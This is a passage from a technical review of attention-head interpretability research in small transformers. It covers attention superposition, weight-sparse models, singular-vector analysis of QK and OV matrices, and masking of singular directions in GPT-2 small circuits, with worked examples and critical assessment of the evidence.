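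In context A both heads are active. Their B and C terms cancel and leave 2A, so answer A scores highest by two units. In context B only X is active, so B gets 2, A gets 1 and C gets −2. In context C only Y is active, so C gets 2, A gets 1 and B gets −2. The correct answer scores highest in all three contexts, but the margin is only one unit in contexts B and C because the active head also adds a unit to A.

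No head is dedicated to task A. In context A, ablating Y leaves X and changes the answer to B, while ablating X changes it to C. Each head on its own looks like a specialist in a different task that sometimes activates at the wrong time, and the mechanism for A is visible only in their sum. This would count as attention superposition in the strict sense, but the example is only arithmetic, not a trained model.

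Chughtai and colleagues chose factual recall because they hoped to find this arrangement there. A language model can recall many more kinds of fact than it has heads, so it would benefit from selecting combinations of heads according to the question. That requires information about the relation ("country of") to reach the final token and control which heads attend to the subject. They found too little of this for the hypothesis to hold. They also speculate, without testing the idea, that the name-mover heads in the IOI circuit and the heads that work against them may form a single unit, which would explain why training produces heads that lower the correct answer's score.

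### Regression with too few heads for separate pairs

In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) found heads that serve several tasks in a model that had to learn its own queries and keys. They trained a one-layer softmax attention model on sequences of 40 examples. Each example consisted of six random numbers and two responses, and the model had to predict both responses for six new numbers. The first response depended on numbers 1 to 4 and the second on numbers 3 to 6, with new coefficients in every sequence.

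The model needs two kinds of head to predict a single response well. Positive heads attend more to examples that resemble the new one and add their responses, while negative heads attend more to examples that differ from it and subtract theirs. Together they approximate one step of gradient descent, a standard way to fit a line, and make smaller errors than a single head.

With four heads, each response had its own positive head and negative head, and each pair ignored the two irrelevant numbers. With two heads, both heads were used for both responses and could not separate the relevant numbers from the irrelevant ones. With three heads, all three were used for both responses, but the model reached about the same predictor as the four-head model. One of the three was a negative head for the first response and a positive head for the second.

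The attention scores in these models are small, which makes the sharing easy to follow. The weight of number $j$ in the prediction of response $n$ is approximately proportional to

$$\sum_h \mu_n^{(h)}\, \omega_j^{(h)},$$

where $\omega_j^{(h)}$ is how strongly head $h$ compares examples on number $j$, and $\mu_n^{(h)}$ is how much the head adds to response $n$. For each response, the values of $\mu$ sum to zero over the heads. Here is a simplified solution with round numbers, close in form to the one the model learned:

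| Head | $\mu$, response 1 | $\mu$, response 2 | $\omega$, numbers 1–2 | $\omega$, numbers 3–4 | $\omega$, numbers 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

For response 1, the weight of numbers 1 and 2 is (−1)(0) + (2)(1) + (−1)(−1) = 3. The same calculation gives 3 for numbers 3 and 4, and 0 for numbers 5 and 6. For response 2, the weights of these three pairs are 0, 3 and 3. Each response uses the right numbers, though no single head is responsible for either response.

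He and colleagues call this superposition, and it is the best example from a trained model of heads that each serve several tasks. It falls short of the strict definition because there are two tasks and three heads. The unwanted terms also cancel exactly in this approximation, whereas some error was unavoidable in the model with five behaviours in two heads. The two responses need two different sets of $\mu$ values that each sum to zero, which takes at least three heads. As with the skip-trigrams, the model had too few heads for the most obvious algorithm but enough for the one it learned. The three-head solution varied between training runs, so there may be many equally good ways to divide the tasks among the heads.

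### Training a transformer with few connections

In all of these toy models, training could spread computation across the heads. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent such spreading throughout a transformer in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, and after every update they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries kept during training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network.

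A neuron with only a few connections can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many entries. Weight sparsity also gives attention heads a privileged basis, which they normally lack, because rotating a sparse matrix generally fills in its zeros. Gao and colleagues could therefore build circuits whose nodes are single neurons, single query, key or value coordinates (which they call channels), and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight.

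They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they trained a mask to find the circuit, the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when all other nodes were fixed at their average activations. At the same task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one trained without the constraint) with a similar overall prediction loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

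The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the end of the string attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, and copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

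The mechanism uses one query-key channel and one value channel of the head, and most of the team's models had 16 dimensions per head. So even in a model trained to keep its mechanisms apart, this one is most naturally described in units smaller than a whole head. The two neurons and two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning across all the training text.

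Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head responds if the average is high enough. Because the average falls as the list gets longer, the team predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a flat one. The intact network made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs is stronger evidence for this description than good performance on the task used to find the circuit.

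This tidy description took some manual work, however. The researchers removed a later attention layer that amplified the first head's signal, and rescaled the original signal to compensate. They concluded that the layer was redundant here, but warned that rescaling freely can hide superposition. They also hand-picked three circuits to study because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

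The method reduces polysemanticity without removing it. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful even to these models, or that much wider models would eliminate it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of the dense models used for comparison.

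### The cost, and the way back to ordinary models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because current chips are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce frontier models.

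A sparse model could still be a useful guide to a dense one. To test this, the team trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model. Before every attention and MLP layer, "bridges" translate each model's activations into the other's. Training partly aimed to let a computation start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same predictions as the dense model. The team then changed one channel of the sparse model, translated the change through a bridge and applied it to the dense model.

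Editing a channel for the type of quotation mark so that a double mark looked like a single one steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark. A similar edit to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon also worked, but less strongly.

These edits show that a concept found in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that affects the dense one, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The bridges were trained to make the two models' activations interchangeable, and many different computations could use a direction that encodes the type of quotation mark. The long-list error appeared in dense models without any bridge, which is an independent hint of a shared mechanism, but dense models could fail on long lists for other reasons. Gao and colleagues call the bridge results preliminary.

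Toy models and sparse models show that ordinary training methods can produce both shared and separated mechanisms. Which kind appears in these models depends on conditions the experimenters chose. Attention superposition appeared in the January 2024 model when the OV matrices were sparse and tended to disappear when they were dense. In the regression model, adding a fourth head was enough to replace shared heads with dedicated ones. Nobody has measured the equivalent conditions in a large language model, so finding out how often each kind occurs there requires studying the model's own weights and activations.

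## Why singular vectors of attention weights can match features

A trained head's weights may already contain the information needed to divide the head into smaller parts. Singular value decomposition is an obvious way to look for that information, since it splits a QK or OV matrix into rank-one parts without further training. But it can split any matrix, including a random one, and the parts aren't unique when singular values are equal, so they may not match the features the model uses.

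In 2022, interpretability researchers found an early sign of a match when they decomposed the OV matrices and MLP weights of GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model. They passed each singular vector through the unembedding to find the tokens with the highest scores. For many vectors, these tokens shared an obvious theme, such as fire or newspapers. Random matrices produced no themes. The method had little success with the model's QK matrices. Themes are also weak evidence of a mechanism, because the same decomposition finds them in a table of how often each word appears in each document, where no mechanism exists.

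### Narrow channels between heads

Later studies looked at what one head passes to another. In the IOI circuit, S-inhibition heads such as 8.6 write a signal that changes where the name-mover head 9.9 attends. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) asked whether this signal occupies only a few dimensions of the residual stream, and whether they could identify those dimensions from the weights alone.

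They started from the composition score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed in 2021. It measures how strongly a matrix $W_1$ that writes to the residual stream feeds a later matrix $W_2$ that reads from it:

$$C(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}.$$

Here $\lVert W \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$. For whole heads of GPT-2 small, the score was mostly noise, and heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore replaced $W_1$ with one of its singular directions, $\sigma u v^\top$. The singular value $\sigma$ then cancels, and the score reduces to $\lVert W_2 u \rVert / \lVert W_2 \rVert_F$, which depends only on how strongly the later head responds to $u$.

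With this change, individual directions stood out. Direction 8.6.2 (layer, head and direction, all counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's connection to head 9.9. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant direction. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, fed the S-inhibition heads mainly through two directions.

Merullo and colleagues found no such channel from the previous-token head 4.11 to the induction head 5.5. One plausible reason is that an induction head depends on the identity of the previous token, which could be any of thousands, and one or two dimensions cannot carry that much information.

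To test the channels, the team zeroed one singular value at a time and measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the direction with the highest composition score from one S-inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7–14%, but had little effect in head 7.3. In another test, they kept only one direction in each S-inhibition head. The difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the highest-scoring direction, and to 0.04 when they kept the one with the largest singular value.

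The team then replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the vector that direction 8.10.1 writes. Multiples of one sign steered the mover head away from the first name in the sentence, and multiples of the opposite sign steered it away from the second. This refines Wang and colleagues' finding from patching the S-inhibition heads together, by showing that one direction in one head is enough to carry a position signal. Swapping the channel's signals between closely matched sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference, but made the model choose the other name in only 35% of cases. The channel is therefore important, but other parts of the model also influence the choice of name.

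The same channel helps explain why the model does worse on longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and tested whether it could name the missing one. They varied the signals of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together, which gave a three-dimensional space, and recorded which object the mover head attended to at each point. Each object had its own region of the space, but the regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects. When the team set the signals to a region suited to the correct answer's position, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects it rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. Choosing the region requires knowing the answer's position in advance, so the result shows that the channel can select an object, but the intervention doesn't give the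 model a better way to find the right one.

Composition scores also suggested connections that earlier work had missed. Direction 8.3.0 scored highly with the mover head 9.9, and head 8.3 attends to plausible continuations. For example, it attends to "pork" more strongly from "eating" than from "drinking". But adding the direction to the residual stream did not consistently shift 9.9's attention. A high score shows that one head can influence another, but researchers have to run the model to find out what that influence does.

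### Attention scores from a few directions

Composition scores describe which signals a head could receive on any text. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, instead looked at which directions a head uses on a particular prompt. They wrote the attention score as a sum over the singular directions of the QK matrix:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, (u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j).$$

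Both singular vectors read from the residual stream here, $u_k$ at the attending position and $v_k$ at the attended one. A term is large when each position has a large component along its vector. Each head of GPT-2 small has 64 such terms. Franco and Crovella add a constant entry to each $x$ so that the formula also covers the head's biases.

To separate signal from noise, they discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. Suppose a score of 13 is the sum of 9, 5, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −2. The last four terms sum to −1, so they are noise, and the 9 and the 5 are the signal. Across 256 IOI prompts, when a head put more than half its attention on one token, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer and often only two or three. The signal also had few terms on 256 unrelated passages.

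The selected terms also fit what was known about the heads. The S-inhibition head 8.6 used about the same six directions across prompts. The previous-token head 4.11 mostly used one direction, which seems to be enough to recognise an adjacent position. Head 3.0 used a broad set, as expected of a head that compares whole tokens to check whether they are identical. When these heads were not attending strongly, they used different sets of directions.

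Franco and Crovella then traced where the signals came from. For each head, they measured how much every earlier head had written along the directions in use, kept the largest contributors, and repeated the process from those heads. Many earlier heads seemed to contribute when they didn't select directions, but with the selection, the trace recovered many of the connections in the IOI circuit. After they kept only the most frequent connections, the trace contained 69% of the circuit's heads, and 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to the circuit. Removing a signal from an earlier head's output typically changed the length of the residual stream vector by less than 1%, but almost every removal they tested lowered the logit difference, and strengthening the signal raised it.

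Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, gave the search a causal definition. In a summary titled *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they state the goal as finding the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that, if the components had not written to that subspace, the attention would not have occurred. They also replaced the raw score with relative attention, the score for one token minus the average score for the others:

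$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l \neq j} s_{il},$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so only differences between scores matter.

Franco and Crovella report that this method finds a circuit for a single prompt in one run of the model, and that it revealed a surprising amount of coordination across heads. Some singular vectors are nearly identical in several heads, so describing each head separately would make one shared signal look like several. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines the method to produce less noisy circuits, whose signals can often be described briefly in ordinary language.

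### A toy model whose features are known

These methods work best if singular vectors match features, or at least if a few of them span the space in which a feature lies. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigated when and why that would happen. By alignment they mean that a feature has a high cosine similarity with a singular vector of the QK matrix. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

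Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so they extended the toy model of Elhage, Hume and colleagues. Each token is a sum of features with random strengths, and the model learns both the feature directions and a way to recover the strengths from the sum. Franco and colleagues added one attention head. They chose pairs of features and trained the head to attend when the first member of a pair is present in the attending token and the second in the attended token. The total loss is

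$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}.$$

The first term penalises overlap that makes features hard to tell apart, and the second penalises attention that differs from the target.

The first experiment had 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features formed ten pairs, each pointing in two opposite directions. When the team added a head that had to detect one pair of features, its QK matrix had a single large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector matched the query feature, and the right one matched the key feature. These two features also became perpendicular to all the others.

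The second experiment had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the head had to detect 20 pairs. The target score was 26 for the first pair and fell by one for each later pair. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the target scores.

In a smaller run with four pairs, the team tracked the alignment over 10,000 training steps. The singular vector for the most important query feature moved into place by about step 1,500, while the feature hardly changed. The second singular vector moved until about step 4,000, and then the second feature shifted abruptly. So the weights moved towards the features, but the features also moved, probably because this reduced interference.

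Alignment persisted despite large changes in $\lambda$, the number of features and the size of the head. It failed when features were so rare that the pairs hardly ever occurred in training. But the head's task already consisted of separate pairs, so the results show that training can find such a structure, not that real attention tasks have it.

### What happens when features overlap

Franco and colleagues also proved a result for a head that has to detect one pair. Let $a_1, \dots, a_N$ be the features that can occur in the attending token and $b_1, \dots, b_N$ those that can occur in the attended one, all of length 1. Define

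$$G_a = \sum_n a_n a_n^\top, \qquad G_b = \sum_n b_n b_n^\top.$$

If the head should attend when $a_1$ and $b_1$ are present, their Theorem 1 states that the best QK matrix has rank one, with singular vectors

$$u \propto G_a^{-1} a_1, \qquad v \propto G_b^{-1} b_1.$$

Take two query features, $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.6. Then

$$G_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_a^{-1} a_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

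This vector has a cosine of only 0.8 with $a_1$, but it is perpendicular to $a_2$, since $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$. The readings for different tokens show why that is useful:

| Features in the token | Reading along $a_1$ | Reading along $(1, -0.75)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $a_2$ only | 0.6 | 0 |
| both | 1.6 | 1 |

A head that read along $a_1$ itself would respond partly to $a_2$, while the tilted vector responds only to $a_1$. So when features overlap, a singular vector is a *detector* for a feature and can point in a noticeably different direction from the feature itself. Here the head detects the first feature with $(1, -0.75)$, but the model represents that feature as $(1, 0)$. Multiplying the detector by $G_a$ recovers $(1, 0)$, but this requires knowing how all the features are arranged.

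Franco and colleagues describe such features as correlated, referring to the angles between their directions. The theorem assumes that features occur independently. If two features always occurred together in real text, the head would not need to separate them, and a singular vector could match their sum.

A corollary covers features spread evenly over all directions. In that case, $G_a$ and $G_b$ are multiples of the identity matrix, and the singular vectors point exactly along $a_1$ and $b_1$. Three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another satisfy this condition, but they still interfere despite the exact alignment. If the key features have the same arrangement, a token with $a_2$ and a token with $b_2$ each give a reading of −½, so the head gives this wrong pair a score of $(-½)(-½) = ¼$, compared with 1 for the correct pair.

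The argument also proves less than the theorem suggests. When there are more features than dimensions, usually no QK matrix gives a score of 1 to the chosen pair and 0 to every other pair. The proof therefore uses as its target the matrix $\alpha\, G_a^{-1} a_1 (G_b^{-1} b_1)^\top$ for some positive $\alpha$, which is the best least-squares fit to those scores. It then shows that a head trained to reproduce this matrix's attention has no other optimum. So the formula for the singular vectors comes from the choice of target. The toy experiments are useful independent evidence because they set the target directly from the features.

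A second theorem guarantees approximate alignment when features are spread almost evenly. Its measure of unevenness is zero for a perfectly even spread, and the guarantee holds only up to about 0.2 if both sides are equally uneven. Franco and colleagues estimated this measure in GPT-2 small, using 24,576 SAE features per layer as stand-ins for the true features. They got values between 10 and 55, so the theorem does not guarantee alignment in that model.

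They tested this range in the toy model by stretching a fixed set of features along a random direction and training only the head. The mean cosine between each feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75, even at stretches close to the maximum seen in GPT-2. A random vector in ten dimensions has a mean cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of ten perpendicular axes, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The eight features of interest were also perpendicular to one another before the stretching, which favoured alignment.

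The third theorem gives a condition under which the two key features are perpendicular. It holds the QK matrix fixed, assumes that the first feature pair has already aligned, and lets the second pair move. The loss includes a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(b_1^\top b_2)^2$ for overlap between the key features $b_1$ and $b_2$. If the lowest possible attention loss can be achieved with $b_1$ and $b_2$ perpendicular, they will be perpendicular at the optimum. This follows almost directly from the penalty. A language model's loss has no such term, so the result applies only to the extent that interference harms the model's predictions in a similar way.

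### More features than directions

The toy model has only one head, so no other head uses its residual stream. In the 100-feature experiment, 40 perpendicular features would leave 10 dimensions for the other 60. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with up to 64 singular vectors on each side, which makes up to 9,216 query-side vectors in a stream of 768 dimensions. Vectors from different heads must often overlap or coincide, and a feature that several heads use cannot be perpendicular to everything else that matters. Franco and colleagues leave models with several heads to future work.

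Overlap between features is also a problem within one head. Singular vectors on the same side are perpendicular, so they cannot exactly match two features whose cosine with each other is 0.6. The best perpendicular pair still has a cosine of about 0.95 with each feature. But if a head uses 20 features that all overlap this much, the best possible average cosine falls to about 0.78. Singular vectors can therefore align well with a few overlapping features but poorly with a large family of related ones, such as the names of countries.

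The rank of a head's QK matrix also limits how many features can have their own singular vector, because the matrix has no more singular vectors on each side than its rank. Franco and colleagues trained heads with five dimensions to detect between five and ten pairs of query and key features. The most important pairs each had their own singular direction, while the least important ones all shared the direction with the smallest singular value. The head could not tell apart the pairs that shared a direction, so it could wrongly match the query feature of one with the key feature of another.

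Franco and Crovella had suggested a different outcome in 2024. They expected a head's features to be nearly perpendicular, and thought each feature would more likely correspond to a combination of a few singular vectors than to a single one. A head could then detect more features than it has dimensions, because there are many more combinations than vectors. The decomposition would still help narrow down where a signal lies, but an individual singular vector might have no meaning of its own.

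Even perpendicular features can share a singular vector. Suppose a head should attend from a token with feature $a$ to any token with $b_1$ or $b_2$, with equal strength. The natural QK matrix is $a b_1^\top + a b_2^\top = a(b_1 + b_2)^\top$. This matrix has rank one, and its right singular vector points along the average of $b_1$ and $b_2$, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. The head that Luger and colleagues linked to relevant content may work this way. Its singular vector would then match the broader category that includes both features, which is arguably a better description of what the head detects.

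Most recent language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. The head then has a different QK matrix for every distance between tokens, and Merullo and colleagues could not calculate query or key composition scores for such models. In a study they describe as preliminary, Franco and colleagues added RoPE to the toy model and found that features still aligned with the singular vectors of the unrotated matrix. Features whose effect did not depend on position ended up in the parts of the head that rotate slowly.

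### How much sparse scores prove

Since the true features of a language model are unknown, Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If features match singular vectors, and a head attends because of only a few features, then only a few terms of the relative attention should be large. They measured this with

$$S = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k |c_k|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k c_k^2},$$

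where $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the contributions of the singular directions. $S$ is 1 when all contributions are the same size and $1/n$ when only one is nonzero.

In the toy model, $S$ fell during training for tokens that contained features of interest and stayed much higher for other tokens. The team then tracked 12 heads of Pythia-160M, a small language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, on one IOI prompt. $S$ fell similarly, although some heads did not become very sparse. By the end of training, one to four directions were usually enough to reach the full relative attention. In GPT-2, on 128 IOI prompts, a small number of directions was also enough for most heads.

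A matrix with a few very large singular values would produce sparse scores without any alignment. To rule this out, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors of the Pythia heads but kept the singular values, and the fall in $S$ disappeared. The largest contributions also often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. The sparsity therefore depends on how the particular vectors relate to the tokens.

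The small number of directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because positive and negative terms cancel. If the 64 terms were independent random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, and their sum was positive, the largest two to five terms would typically be enough to reach it. The rotation test and the change during training are more convincing. So is the earlier finding that head 8.6 used nearly the same directions on many prompts, since with random cancellation the directions would differ each time.

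Even if the sparsity is genuine, the singular vectors may not match features. If a head detects two features that both lie in the plane of $u_1$ and $u_2$, at 45 degrees to each vector, the score has at most two large terms, but neither vector is a feature. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may match directions common to many features. Relative attention removes anything that all the attended tokens share, but not a direction along which they vary a lot.

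In Pythia, the directions that matter most on a given prompt can have small singular values. In the toy model, several features shared the direction with the smallest singular value when the head had too few directions to give each feature its own. If the same happens in language models, some of the directions that matter most on a prompt could be the least likely to represent a single feature.

There is therefore good evidence that a head's score on a given prompt often depends on a small part of the space it can read, and that singular vectors help locate that part. The evidence that individual vectors are features comes mainly from the toy model and from selected cases such as the position signal in the S-inhibition heads. Removing directions, one at a time or with learned masks, can show whether the model uses them, but a direction can affect the output without representing a single feature.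 A more direct test would compare a head's singular vectors with features found by another method. Franco and colleagues had SAE features for every layer of GPT-2 small, but used them only to measure how unevenly features are spread.

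## Masking singular directions in known circuits

Merullo and colleagues tested a few singular directions in the IOI circuit by removing or changing them. Ahmad and colleagues did this for every singular direction of GPT-2 small at once, on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already mapped. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether well-known heads contain smaller working parts.

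### How the masks work

Ahmad and colleagues include the biases in the decomposition by adding a constant 1 to the input vector, as Franco and Crovella did, and writing the biases into extra rows or columns of the weight matrices. Each head has a QK matrix with 64 singular directions and an OV matrix with 65, because the bias adds one. Each MLP layer has one matrix before the nonlinearity, with 769 directions, and one after it, with 768. The 12 layers have 37,020 directions in total.

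Every direction gets a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. In the OV and MLP matrices, the mask controls where the direction's input comes from:

$$\text{output} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top \big( m_k\, x + (1 - m_k)\, x_{\text{corrupt}} \big).$$

Here $x_{\text{corrupt}}$ is the activation at the same place when the model runs on a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. For a pronoun prompt about David, the altered prompt could be the same text about Mary. A direction with a mask of 1 is applied to the activation from the original prompt, and one with a mask of 0 is applied to $x_{\text{corrupt}}$. Later layers therefore still receive an output of normal size, which they might not if the direction were set to zero.

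The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{masked}}) + \lambda \sum_k m_k.$$

The second term, an L1 penalty, pushes masks towards zero. Since $\lambda$ is 0.00015, keeping a direction in full reduces the total loss only if it lowers the KL divergence by more than 0.00015.

Ahmad and colleagues treat QK matrices differently, scaling each direction by its mask without substituting anything. A substitute would add a second set of attention scores, computed from the altered prompt, to the same softmax. Because the original and altered prompts are so similar, the substitute score might be close to the real one, and training would then lower the mask even if the head depended on the direction.

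The same problem can arise in the OV and MLP matrices, where the team does use substitutes. If a direction carries the same signal in both prompts, replacing it has no effect, however much the model relies on it. For example, one direction of head 11.7 writes strongly towards "her" and "she" and has a singular value of 22.07, more than twice that of any other gender or number direction the team lists. But its average activation is similar in "he" prompts (0.755) and "she" prompts (0.774), and its mask is almost zero. An OV or MLP mask therefore shows whether a direction carries the difference between two prompts, while a QK mask shows whether the head relies on the direction at all.

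### How much of the behaviour survives

The team used two tasks besides IOI. In Greater-Than, a prompt like "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" should continue with a number above 14. In Gender Pronoun, a prompt like "So David is a really great friend, isn't" should continue with "he".

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, masked | Exact match |
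|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not reported | not reported | 0.33 |
| Gender Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

A direction counts as kept if its mask is above 0.01, so some kept directions are mostly masked out. The percentages correspond to about 3,200 directions for IOI, 1,800 for Greater-Than and 1,200 for Gender Pronoun. If the IOI directions were spread evenly, each QK matrix would keep about 6 of its 64.

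Ahmad and colleagues give two sparsity figures for each task. For IOI, the relative sparsity is 91.32%, which is the share of the 37,020 directions that the mask removed. The full sparsity is 98.66%, but it is calculated as if every 769-by-769 QK matrix had 769 directions, when at most 64 can have a nonzero singular value. A mask that removed nothing would already be about 85% sparse by that count, so the relative figure is the better measure of what the masks achieved.

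The team describes the masked models as highly faithful to the original, which is fair for Gender Pronoun but generous for the other two tasks. A KL divergence of 0.21 is what results if the original gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the masked model gives them about 61% and 39%. On IOI, accuracy falls by nine percentage points. The reported standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.07, about what one would expect from random variation between batches of 64 prompts, the size the team used. Over the 1,000 test prompts, a fall this large is unlikely to be chance. (The original's 0.79 is far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found, probably because they compared only the two names, and here the right name has to beat every other token.)

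Exact match is presumably the share of prompts where the masked and original models make the same top prediction. On Greater-Than, they agree only a third of the time. Some mismatches may still be correct answers, since any number from 15 to 99 correctly continues the treaty sentence, and a switch from 28 to 30 would count as a mismatch. A better test would measure how much probability the masked model gives to valid years. Without it, the results do not show that the 1,800 directions preserve the model's ability to compare numbers.

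Ahmad and colleagues also state that their masks give a much lower KL divergence than keeping random directions or those with the largest singular values, but the appendix they cite for details contains no figures for this comparison. They also don't compare their masks with masks on whole heads and layers, which would show how much of the saving comes from removing directions within them.

The masks agree with earlier work on which heads matter. On IOI, the QK masks are higher on average in name-mover heads, backup name-mover heads and the heads that counteract them than in other heads, although training used no information about the known circuit. The high masks in backup heads are a little surprising, since Wang and colleagues found that most of the copying does not go through these heads in an intact model. The masking itself may have damaged the main name movers enough to make the backups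 necessary.

### Three directions in head 9.6

Head 9.6 is one of the three name movers in the IOI circuit. Ahmad and colleagues looked at QK directions with high masks and measured how much each one adds to the attention score of every token in the prompt. They gave three of the directions a role:

| Direction | Proposed role | Mask | Contribution to the attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detects the start of the sequence | 0.53 | Very high for the first token, negligible or negative for the rest |
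| 7 | Separates names from actions | 0.64 | +3.52 on average for names, −4.44 for words like "went" and "gave" |
| 28 | Detects prominent names | 0.97 | 5.22 for the first "Kevin", 2.07 for the second, 0.15 for "of" |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head performs several independent computations, but it is at least as natural to see the three contributions as parts of a single computation of where to attend. All three are added together before the softmax, on the same prompt, and directions 7 and 28 both favour names. The line-width head that Luger and colleagues studied is a better example of separate computations, because its three behaviours occur on different token pairs.

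Direction 7 moderately influences that decision. It contributes an average of +3.52 to the head's scores for names and −4.44 to its scores for verbs, a difference of about 8. GPT-2 small divides its scores by 8 before the softmax, so removing the direction would reduce the head's attention to a name, relative to a verb, by a factor of about 2.7.

This calculation does not show that the direction's function is to separate names from verbs, because the two differ in many ways, such as capitalisation, grammatical role and typical position. A direction that responds to any of these differences would separate names from verbs in IOI prompts, which contain few other kinds of content word. The mask of 0.64 is evidence that direction 7 helps to reproduce the original model's predictions, but the contrast between names and verbs may not be the reason. The label for direction 28 has a similar problem,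 because "and" gets a contribution between 2.92 and 3.85, more than the second "Kevin".

One could test the label by removing only direction 7, checking whether attention shifts from names to verbs, and repeating the test on ordinary text. Even this test could mislead, because changing a subspace can sometimes trigger mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use. Ahmad and colleagues did not run such a test on head 9.6, and they acknowledge that separating causes from correlates remains an open problem for their method. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) later edited learned pieces of the QK matrix in head 4.11, a previous-token head, and found that attention to the previous token fell at many positions. This ties those pieces to the head's behaviour more directly than a mask does.

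In the Greater-Than results, the token a direction favours is a poor guide to whether the masked model keeps that direction. In head 9.1, direction 26 gives its highest score to the last two digits of the year in 90.9% of prompts, yet its mask is almost zero. Direction 59 does so less often, in 81.8% of prompts, but has a mask of 1. Training may have dropped direction 26 because other directions serve the same function.

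Labels based on a single task can also hide a more general function. Head 5.5 is one of GPT-2 small's induction heads, but Ahmad and colleagues describe several of its directions as strengthening attention to the digits that end the year. The treaty prompt ends in "13", which occurred earlier and was followed by "14", so ordinary induction would explain attention to the "14" without any year-specific function.

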